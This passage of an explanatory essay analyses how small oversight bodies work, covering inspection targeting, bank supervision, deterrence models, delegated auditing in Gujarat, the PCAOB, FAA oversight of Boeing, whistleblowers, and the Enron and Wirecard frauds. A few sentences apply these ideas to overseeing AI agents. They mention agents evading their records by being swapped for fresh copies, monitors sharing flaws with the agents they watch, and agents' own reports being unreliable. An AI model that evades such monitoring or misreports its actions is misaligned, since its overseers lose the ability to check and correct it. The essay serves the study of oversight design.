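This doesn't mean that inspectors should always choose whom to visit. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They could measure the value of the regulator's judgement only because they had random visits to compare with. An agency that makes no random visits can't tell whether its inspectors choose well, or whether an inspector is sparing his friends.

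### Banks that look safe on paper

Targeting is especially easy to manipulate when the organizations being overseen supply the data. A bank can disguise a bad loan by lending the borrower more money to keep up the payments. The bank's reported losses stay low, and a supervisor who chooses which banks to inspect by their reported losses will not inspect it.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studied unexpected inspections of Italian banks. The Bank of Italy's selection of banks to inspect was close to random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing (unlikely to be repaid in full). Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that banks tend to misreport losses and prop up weak borrowers unless someone checks. They also found that lending fell for a time after the inspections, but that the wider economy benefited.

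Software can do some of this work. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik find that when Brazil's central bank acted on problems its supervisory software had flagged, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weaker firms. Such software can check every bank's reports, which a small staff can't. But it would probably miss false figures that are consistent with one another, so inspectors would still need to open some loan files at banks it hasn't flagged.

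Extra supervisory attention seems to make a bank safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra supervisory hours, with similar banks in other districts that don't. The closely watched banks had steadier earnings, and their share of non-performing loans was roughly 15 to 25 percent lower. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

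Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility. This comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because a bank that dominates its district may face less competition and have less need to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

### How one sanction can restrain many

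A small group of inspectors can also achieve more by announcing where it will focus. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, argue that a tax agency might do better to audit people whose names begin with A–M more often than those with N–Z, even if both groups are equally likely to cheat.

Suppose 1,000 people can each gain $100 by cheating, and anyone caught must repay it and pay a $900 fine, so a 10 percent risk of an audit deters them. The agency can do 50 audits. If it spreads them over everyone, each person faces a 5 percent risk, which deters nobody who calculates the odds. If it announces that it will audit only the 500 people whose names start with A through M, those 500 face a 10 percent risk and comply. The other 500 cheat, as they would have if the audits had been spread over everyone.

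Concentrating the audits works only because of the threshold. If each small increase in risk deterred a few more people, spreading the audits evenly could do as well or better. Concentration also fails if people can move into the exempt group, as a firm might by relocating. Many taxpayers would object to an audit rate based on their surname. The method also doesn't help an agency keep up with growth, since the same 50 audits control 500 people whether the population is a thousand or a million.

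Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer's paper *The Dynamics of Deterrence* offers a more ambitious method for an overseer who can't punish every violator. Suppose 100 people can each gain $100 a month by violating a rule. The overseer sees every violation but can punish only ten people a month, and each punishment costs the violator $500. If all 100 violate, each has a 10 percent risk of punishment and an expected cost of $50, so they keep violating the rule. If only 20 violate, each has a 50 percent risk and an expected cost of $250, so they stop. The tipping point is 50 violators, where the expected cost equals the $100 gain. Violations spread above that number and die out below it.

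A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect, as Kleiman explained on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If the overseer could punish 25 people a month for a while, the expected cost of violating would rise to $125 even if everyone violated, and people would begin to stop. Once fewer than 50 people were violating, the overseer could go back to punishing at most ten a month. Violations would keep falling towards zero, so it would also punish fewer people than before.

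Kleiman and Kilmer's other proposal, "dynamic concentration", needs no temporary increase. The overseer focuses on a few people until they comply, and can then move on to others because keeping the first group compliant takes few punishments. As an extreme example, suppose the overseer can punish only one person a month, numbers everyone from 1 to 100, and promises to punish the lowest-numbered violator.

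Number 1 is certain of punishment if she violates, so she complies. Number 2 expects her to comply, so he would be the lowest-numbered violator if he violated, and he complies too. The same reasoning applies all the way to number 100. The overseer has restrained 100 people with the threat of one punishment and hasn't had to carry it out. In theory, the list could contain a million names, which would give a scaling exponent of 0.

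The scheme fails if everyone violates at once. Number 1 then gains $100 and loses $500, while the other 99 gain $100 each and go unpunished. They could cover her $400 net loss by paying a little over $4 each. The threat works only while people decide independently and expect those above them on the list to comply.

The scheme is also fragile without collusion. If no threat can deter the person at number 1, she uses up the punishment every month, and everyone below her can violate freely. If such people could be anywhere on the list, the overseer needs at least one more punishment each month than there are such people. If they make up one person in a thousand, that means 11 punishments a month for a population of 10,000 and 10,001 for 10 million, so the number needed again grows roughly in proportion to the population (an exponent of about 1).

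The overseer could instead promise to punish the worst offender. Each polluter then has a reason to be slightly cleaner than the dirtiest, which reduces the most extreme pollution first. The pressure disappears once they all pollute equally. Copies of one AI model that share a flaw might likewise all violate a rule to the same degree.

### Tougher treatment for repeat violators

Escalating enforcement ranks people by their own records. It develops Harrington's proposal to inspect past violators more often. Bank supervisors use a version of it. According to Hirtle and colleagues, the Federal Reserve usually begins by confidentially demanding that a bank fix a problem by a certain date. If the bank doesn't, supervisors can take public action, impose fines, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

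Escalation makes a small first penalty a stronger deterrent. Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a year by ignoring a pollution rule, and has a 10 percent chance of being inspected and fined $1,000. The expected fine is only $100. But if a first violation also puts the factory on a watch list, where extra inspections, paperwork and heavier fines cost it another $9,000, the expected cost rises to $1,000, which is just enough to deter it. A factory that made one honest mistake still pays much less than it would if every violator faced a huge fine.

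Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer studied a real system of this kind in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). The US Environmental Protection Agency labels serious repeat violators of air-pollution rules high-priority violators and fines them more heavily. The researchers modeled how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, and they estimate that pollution would do far more damage without escalation, even with fines held constant. Like the OSHA projections, this estimate comes from simulating a policy that nobody has tried.

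The watch list has to stay short. If 20 of 1,000 factories are on it, visiting each one monthly takes 240 visits a year, and routine inspections of the rest take about 100. If 500 factories violate in the same year and all go on the list, monthly visits would take 6,000. With only 340 available, each factory on the list would get less than one visit a year even if inspectors stopped all routine visits. The threat of being put on the list would then do less to deter first violations, just as violations were becoming common.

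Escalation also depends on violators keeping the same identity. The owner of a factory on the watch list might reopen it under another name, but inspectors would easily recognise the building. A company could replace an AI agent that had a bad record with a fresh copy in seconds, so inspectors would have to keep records on the model or the company that runs it. Escalation can't prevent a disaster caused by a first violation.

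## What happens when oversight is delegated to others?

Oversight bodies stay small partly because others do most of the checking. Under delegated oversight, an agency relies on another party's checks and supervises that party instead of checking everything itself. The other party often works for the overseen organization or is paid by it. The agency's payroll is therefore only a small part of what oversight costs.

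### The chain of checkers

In a publicly traded company, checking starts with internal controls, which are rules that make it hard for an employee to steal or falsify records alone. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice is not allowed to approve its payment. Internal auditors, who are also employees, test whether their colleagues follow these rules. An external auditor, an accounting firm that the company pays, then examines the accounts and publishes an opinion on them. The board hires the external auditor and hears from both sets of auditors through its audit committee.

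In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the external auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's members and controls its budget.

The PCAOB costs little compared with the work it supervises. Companies and brokers pay $306 million a year to fund it, according to Canadian Accountant. At the median rate Palmer and colleagues found for the 100 largest US companies in 2016, a company with $100 billion in revenue would pay its auditor about $31 million. Ten such companies would together spend more on audits than the PCAOB collects from everyone. They also pay for internal auditors and for the time other employees spend on internal controls.

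This arrangement works only if each checker passes bad news upward. The company pays nearly everyone lower in the chain, and external auditors can miss or tolerate false accounts for years, as they did at Enron and Wirecard.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose inspectors were better than a lottery at choosing which plants to inspect, oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. No audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

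By 2009, however, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and writing down whatever the plant wanted.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants by lot and made four changes there:

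- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

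Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants to see how truthful auditors were under the old rules. These auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) and that 73 percent were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

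The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

The plants responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28 percent. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves it.

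Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and mainly from cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports changed plants' behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

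### Which change made auditors honest?

The experiment measures only the combined effect of the changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them together. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants fell during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible.

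The repeat readings probably mattered too. When the colleges began rechecking readings at plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate at those plants. They seem to have realised they might be checked there as well. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

No estimate isolates the effect of random assignment or of payment from a common pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor can still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if rechecks sometimes expose it. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring pollution has a reason to invent the numbers.

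Rechecks also help an oversight body stay small by delegating. Suppose an audit firm falsifies 29 percent of its readings. Ten random rechecks have a 97 percent chance of including at least one false reading, whether the firm audits 15 plants or 1,500. The number of rechecks therefore has to grow only with the number of audit firms, which may be much smaller than the number of plants. In practice it would take more than ten rechecks, because pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. The colleges also have to stay honest, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they might eventually collude with the auditors.

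Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, spread among plants, auditors and the regulator, and that the lower pollution was worth $7,300.

Gujarat's regulator approved similar rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so no official can choose a friendly one for a particular plant. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that India's national Environment Audit Rules also provide for random assignment. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they came into force on August 29, 2025.

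### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aircraft makers' employees do much of the safety checking on new aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it has relied on manufacturers' staff for more than 50 years. They know the product, and the agency has few engineers. Boeing pays the authorized representatives who approve its work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of routine, low-risk designs and review new or safety-critical ones itself.

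*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that 47 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Only 25 of the staff were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 of those Boeing employees. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA also delegated a growing share of the tasks needed to certify the aircraft, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

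The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a malfunction.

The inspector general found that FAA officials had not received details of important design changes (Insurance Journal, 2021). In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the House committee blamed Boeing for failing to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny. This made it much harder for the FAA to focus on the riskiest parts of the aircraft, because it relied on Boeing to identify them. A bank that disguises its bad loans misdirects its supervisors in much the same way.

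The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee also found several cases in which authorized representatives knew of important safety information but did not pass it to the FAA. No rule required them to, and some had raised their concerns inside Boeing instead. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

Boeing also withheld information about a fault. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the two members of Congress who led the House investigation, a cockpit alert should have warned pilots when two sensors disagreed about the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing learned that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of 737 MAX aircraft, but it kept building aircraft with the fault and did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots for more than a year.

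More FAA staff would have fixed only part of the problem. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. If they were right, the regulations allowed the FAA to approve an aircraft without understanding one of its most dangerous features.

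### What has changed at Boeing

In December 2020, Congress passed a law to reform certification and strengthen staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing. The law also lets the agency impose larger penalties on manufacturers that pressure authorized representatives, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021, the FAA announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving allegations of such pressure.

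The law also required a panel of experts to review how manufacturers use delegated authority. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had restructured how it managed its roughly 1,000 representatives, but that they still feared retaliation for speaking up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A month later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general judged the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems "not effective" in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

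After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it gave back part of this power, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement could help the FAA judge its delegates, because if its inspectors regularly find more faults than Boeing's staff do, Boeing's staff are probably missing or ignoring some.

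### The auditors' regulator

The PCAOB concentrates on the largest accounting firms. Each year it inspects firms with more than 100 public companies as clients, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Six firms met the threshold for yearly inspection in 2025. Of the 1,444 registered firms, 863 do no relevant audits and so need little attention, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

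In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose audit clients make up about 80 percent of the US stock market's value. Inspectors count an audit as deficient if the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls, even if the accounts are correct.

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. In 2025 it fell to 8 percent. The two other firms inspected yearly had much higher rates, 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and only some at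 random, so these rates don't show how common deficiencies are across all audits.

Audits of brokerage firms are even worse. PCAOB inspectors reviewed 103 of these audits in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). They found faults in 66 percent, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

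The improvement at the Big Four came while the PCAOB was under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent. It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

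CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether the audits really improved that much. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. EY's rate fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years. The post puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. Accounting firms can privately contest draft findings before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review them. The post suggests that firms persuaded either the board or the SEC to remove findings, but calls this speculation.

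The reported deficiency rate depends on how many audits are deficient and on how readily inspectors record a deficiency. A fall from 20 to 8 percent could mean that the firms eliminated three-fifths of their deficiencies, or that they eliminated none and three-fifths of the findings no longer made it into the final reports. The rate could also fall if inspectors chose different audits. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the firms are making real progress.

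Independent repeat inspections, like those in Gujarat, could help answer the question. But most of the inspection process is confidential by law, so outsiders cannot compare draft findings with final ones. Clients' audit committees can ask their auditors about the drafts, and Congress could probably demand to see the drafts.

The PCAOB also uses secrecy as a reward. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. It published two sets of such criticisms on September 1, 2026 (PCAOB (2026)). A firm that expects to lose clients if the criticisms are published has a reason to fix the problems without a fine or a lawsuit.

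### Patrols and fire alarms

An oversight body can also wait for people to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies, which it calls police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

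Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it held few systematic reviews, or "police patrols". McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had sensibly chosen "fire alarms", relying on other people's complaints. Politicians on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that troubles nobody, while complaints direct them to problems that voters care about. The people who complain also do much of the work of finding the problems.

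Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people are breaking a rule. If inspectors examine 1,000 people at random, they find about ten violators. If witnesses report half the violators and also make 500 mistaken complaints, the same inspectors can follow up all 1,000 complaints and find 500 violators, 50 times as many. But if the population grows tenfold and people behave as before, inspectors get 10,000 complaints, so the work can still grow in proportion to the population (an exponent of 1).

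Complaints also miss harms that nobody notices, such as the missing materials in the Indonesian roads that Olken studied. Passengers could not have complained about MCAS before the first crash. Patrols are still needed where victims cannot recognise a violation, or cannot recognise it before it kills them.

### Who uncovers fraud?

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the cases that a company's own management did not disclose, employees revealed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, industry regulators 13 percent, external auditors 10 percent and the SEC only 7 percent. No single group came close to a majority, so most of the cases would still have come to light if any one group had revealed nothing.

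The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members about frauds that employees and managers commit against their own organizations. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the 1,921 cases in its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, and just over half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors uncovered 14 percent of the cases and external auditors 3 percent.

These figures show that official checkers find only a minority of the frauds that come to light. They don't show that external audits are nearly useless, because many of the frauds in the survey were too small to matter to a large company's accounts, and external auditors look mainly for material misstatements. Audits may also deter some frauds, and neither study can count those or the frauds that nobody discovered.

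### What a useful tip requires

Witnesses have to know enough to recognise a violation. Employees have a large advantage because they see documents and conversations that an inspector would have to request. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that differences in access to information help explain who exposed frauds.

Delegated overseers also have to be independent of the people they would report. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution accurately, but under the old rules they depended on the plants for their next contract. Having several witnesses helps only if each decides independently whether to report. If ten people know about a fraud and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. That chance falls to zero if one manager can silence everyone, however many people know. Similarly, AI monitors could fail together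 if they share flaws with the agents they watch.

Finally, speaking up has to be safe. Of the employees in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money can partly offset this danger. In health care, whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the recovered money. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

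Boeing's authorized representatives had the information but little independence or safety in reporting it. After the second crash, other insiders came forward. Over twenty months, Senate Commerce Committee staff gathered information on aviation safety from 57 whistleblowers, many of them from the FAA. There were evidently many informed witnesses, but a fire alarm loses most of its value if the overseer hears from them only after a disaster.

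## Why did auditors and regulators miss the frauds at Enron and Wirecard?

Enron, an American energy trader, and Wirecard, a German payments company, each had a board, a large external auditor and a public regulator, yet both published false accounts for years. Enron's auditor and directors knew a good deal about the transactions that ruined the company and let them go ahead. The people checking Wirecard relied on documents that came from the company, some of them forged.

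### How Enron hid its debts

When Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, it was the largest American company ever to do so. Its managers had made it look more profitable and less indebted than it was, largely through deals with entities they had created. Outsiders had little hope of understanding all of these entities. Enron had formed 3,500, including 441 in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

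A special purpose entity is a separate company created for a narrow purpose, such as holding one asset. According to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, a company could leave such an entity off its own balance sheet only if an independent investor provided at least 3 percent of the entity's capital and controlled the entity.

Suppose a company sets up an entity that borrows $97 million and raises another $3 million from an independent investor. The company can then leave the $97 million out of its own accounts. But if the $3 million secretly came from the company, it must report all of the debt as its own. To tell which is true, an auditor has to find out where the $3 million came from.

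Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran some of the partnerships that did business with the company. A board committee led by William Powers, a new director, investigated these deals and set out its findings in the *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (2002). Enron sold assets to the partnerships and, in five of seven cases, bought them back, sometimes within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The partnerships claimed a profit each time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Such deals added almost $1 billion to Enron's reported earnings for the year to the third quarter of 2001.

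Other methods involved larger sums. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs cites estimates that Enron disguised $7 billion to $8 billion of loans as commodity trades. Enron also left out of its accounts almost $4 billion in possible losses from debts that would fall due if its share price or credit rating dropped.

### What Enron's checkers knew

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, and it had helped design some of the deals that it then audited. In an internal review of Enron's risks, Andersen's staff described some of the company's business as "form over substance transactions". They also warned Enron's directors about "high-risk accounting". Andersen could therefore see that something was wrong without checking a larger sample, but it was unwilling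 to upset a very profitable client.

Enron's directors approved the company's dealings with partnerships that its own finance chief ran. Senate investigators found that the board and its committees met only about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals. Each director received about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the national average, which gave directors a reason not to quarrel with management.

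Managers also withheld information from the board. Powers's committee concluded that the directors lacked important information but also missed the significance of some of what they had, according to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board*. Herbert Winokur, a longtime director who sat on the committee, told Congress that he disagreed with some of its conclusions. Shareholders knew even less because management had tried hard to tell them as little as possible about the partnerships, according to the committee, quoted in CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

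The SEC's staff did not review Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 and 2000, when the fraud was growing fastest. They had finished reviewing the 1996 report in three days and sent no comments. They sent 15 comments on the 1997 report, few of which concerned anything related to the fraud, and closed that review in February 1999. In August 2001, after press reports had questioned Enron's accounting, the staff marked its next annual report for review. That report was due on April 1, 2002, four months after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

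An SEC review might not have exposed Enron's fraud. One SEC employee called the procedure a "desk audit", in which staff check that a company has disclosed what it must and that its statements make sense, but don't verify the figures. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs acknowledges that a company that lied about its revenue could well pass such a review.

But Enron's filings contained signs that a reader could have followed up. The 2000 report took more than 50 pages to list its affiliates. The company was growing extraordinarily fast while its main business changed from energy to trading. At least one large institutional investor had avoided Enron in its actively managed funds since 1998 because the company had so many off-balance-sheet entities.

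In autumn 2001, within about three weeks of the first news of wrongdoing, Enron announced an SEC investigation, its finance chief resigned, and it said it would restate four and a half years of results. When the news broke, all 15 analysts who covered the company for major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares, and ten still were three weeks later. Many of their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business. The credit rating agencies, which didn't have that conflict, rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy.

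### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It lacked the licences to do this itself in many countries outside the European Union, so it said that partner companies there processed the payments and shared the fees with it. Wirecard guaranteed its partners against losses, and claimed that trustees held large sums of its money in escrow to back the guarantees.

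Most of what the public knows about the regulators' conduct in the Wirecard case comes from a 2020 report by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* examined how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts, and it summarises the main accusations that the Financial Times made from 2015 onwards. The newspaper reported that three obscure partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, had supplied over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95 percent of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

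Reporters also checked a list of 34 customers whose payments the Dubai partner had supposedly handled. Eight had gone out of business before the dates of the payments, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. These inquiries needed no legal powers or access to Wirecard's books.

On June 22, 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had reported in escrow accounts probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

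### What Wirecard's checkers did

Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts without qualification year after year. In early 2016 a little-known group called Zatarra published a report that accused the company of fraud and money laundering, and EY brought in its own fraud specialists. They sent 51 questions to Wirecard, which supplied the answers itself. Most of the questions were about people and companies that Zatarra had named. None were about the money that partners owed Wirecard or the money that Wirecard owed merchants, which later became the centre of the scandal.

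EY also failed to check the cash properly. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. An investigator appointed by Germany's parliament during its inquiry into the scandal concluded in 2021 that EY had overlooked signs of fraud and accepted managers' assurances on important points.

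Germany had two bodies to enforce financial reporting rules. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association, examined companies' accounts first, and companies could choose whether to cooperate. BaFin, the public financial regulator, stepped in if a company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts because it was the company's turn in a rotation. Its examiners asked about joint arrangements, of which Wirecard had none, and deferred tax, which was less than 0.05 percent of its balance sheet. They did not examine its trade receivables, the money that customers and partners owed it, which were 18 percent of the balance sheet. They relied on papers the company supplied and one meeting with the company and EY.

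In September 2016 a whistle-blower wrote to FREP that the balances in Wirecard's payments business did not add up, and offered to discuss it. FREP decided the allegations were unfounded and never contacted the whistle-blower. It later told ESMA that confidentiality rules had prevented it from doing so.

FREP waited for a report from an outside investigator Wirecard had hired. The report arrived on December 1, 2016, attached to an email from Wirecard's chief accounting officer. It was one page long, with no signature or addressee, and it stated that some questions were still open. FREP found no error and closed the case the same day.

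BaFin concentrated on Wirecard's critics. In February 2019, after new Financial Times articles drove down the share price, it banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

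BaFin had some reason for its suspicion, because a short seller can make money by spreading a false story as well as by discovering a true one. But it had no good way to tell which this was without examining the accounts. Three days before the ban, it asked FREP to examine the new allegations. ESMA approved the ban, though it later criticised the German authorities.

By October 2019 the accusations had become so detailed that Wirecard's boards hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. FREP decided to wait for the results. In April 2020 KPMG reported that Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for an escrow balance of about €1 billion. KPMG could trace only €85 million that two partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. Wirecard's management told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence.

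Seven weeks later, EY told Wirecard that the banks supposedly holding the €1.9 billion had called the balance confirmations forgeries. Years of examining Wirecard's papers had not settled whether the balances were real, but a direct answer from the banks did so within days.

### Why more documents would not have helped

Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion was easy to sample but hard to recognise as missing. It was equal to about a third of the total assets that the company reported at the end of 2018. An auditor who picked ten euros of those assets at random would have had a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing euros.

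Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's cash is fictitious. Real cash always comes with convincing bank statements. A fraudulent company can produce convincing fakes, say, 95 percent of the time. If the company hands over statements that look right, the auditor should lower the chance of fraud only slightly:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.5 percent

Checking a thousand more statements would add little assurance, because someone who can forge one can usually forge a thousand. Sampling formulas assume that each draw gives the examiner another chance to notice a fault, but here every draw misses the fraud for the same reason.

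Now suppose the auditor writes directly to the bank, and a fraudulent company has only a 5 percent chance of getting the bank to send a false reply, perhaps by bribing an employee. If the bank confirms the balance, the chance of fraud drops to about 0.6 percent, so this one letter lowers it more than the thousand statements did.

The reliability of a confirmation depends on who actually answers the auditor's request. A company can supply a false address for the bank, or an accomplice can pose as a trustee. A confirmation from a trustee the company chose is less reliable than one from the bank, and the auditor has to find the bank's address independently. People inside and outside the company may also collude, which defeats internal controls that rely on one employee to check another.

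Independent confirmation can keep the work of oversight small. Auditors write to a company's banks and large customers to confirm balances, and the number of letters may hardly change when the company's transactions double. A regulator could follow up a few dozen of the largest balances at each company. Similarly, an overseer could check an AI agent's actions in the records of the bank or server it dealt with instead of relying on the agent's own report.

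This remedy suits Wirecard better than Enron. Asking the investors behind Enron's entities directly might have revealed where their money came from. But Andersen already knew enough to worry, and its partners would still have had to act on the answer.

### Too few people or too much trust?

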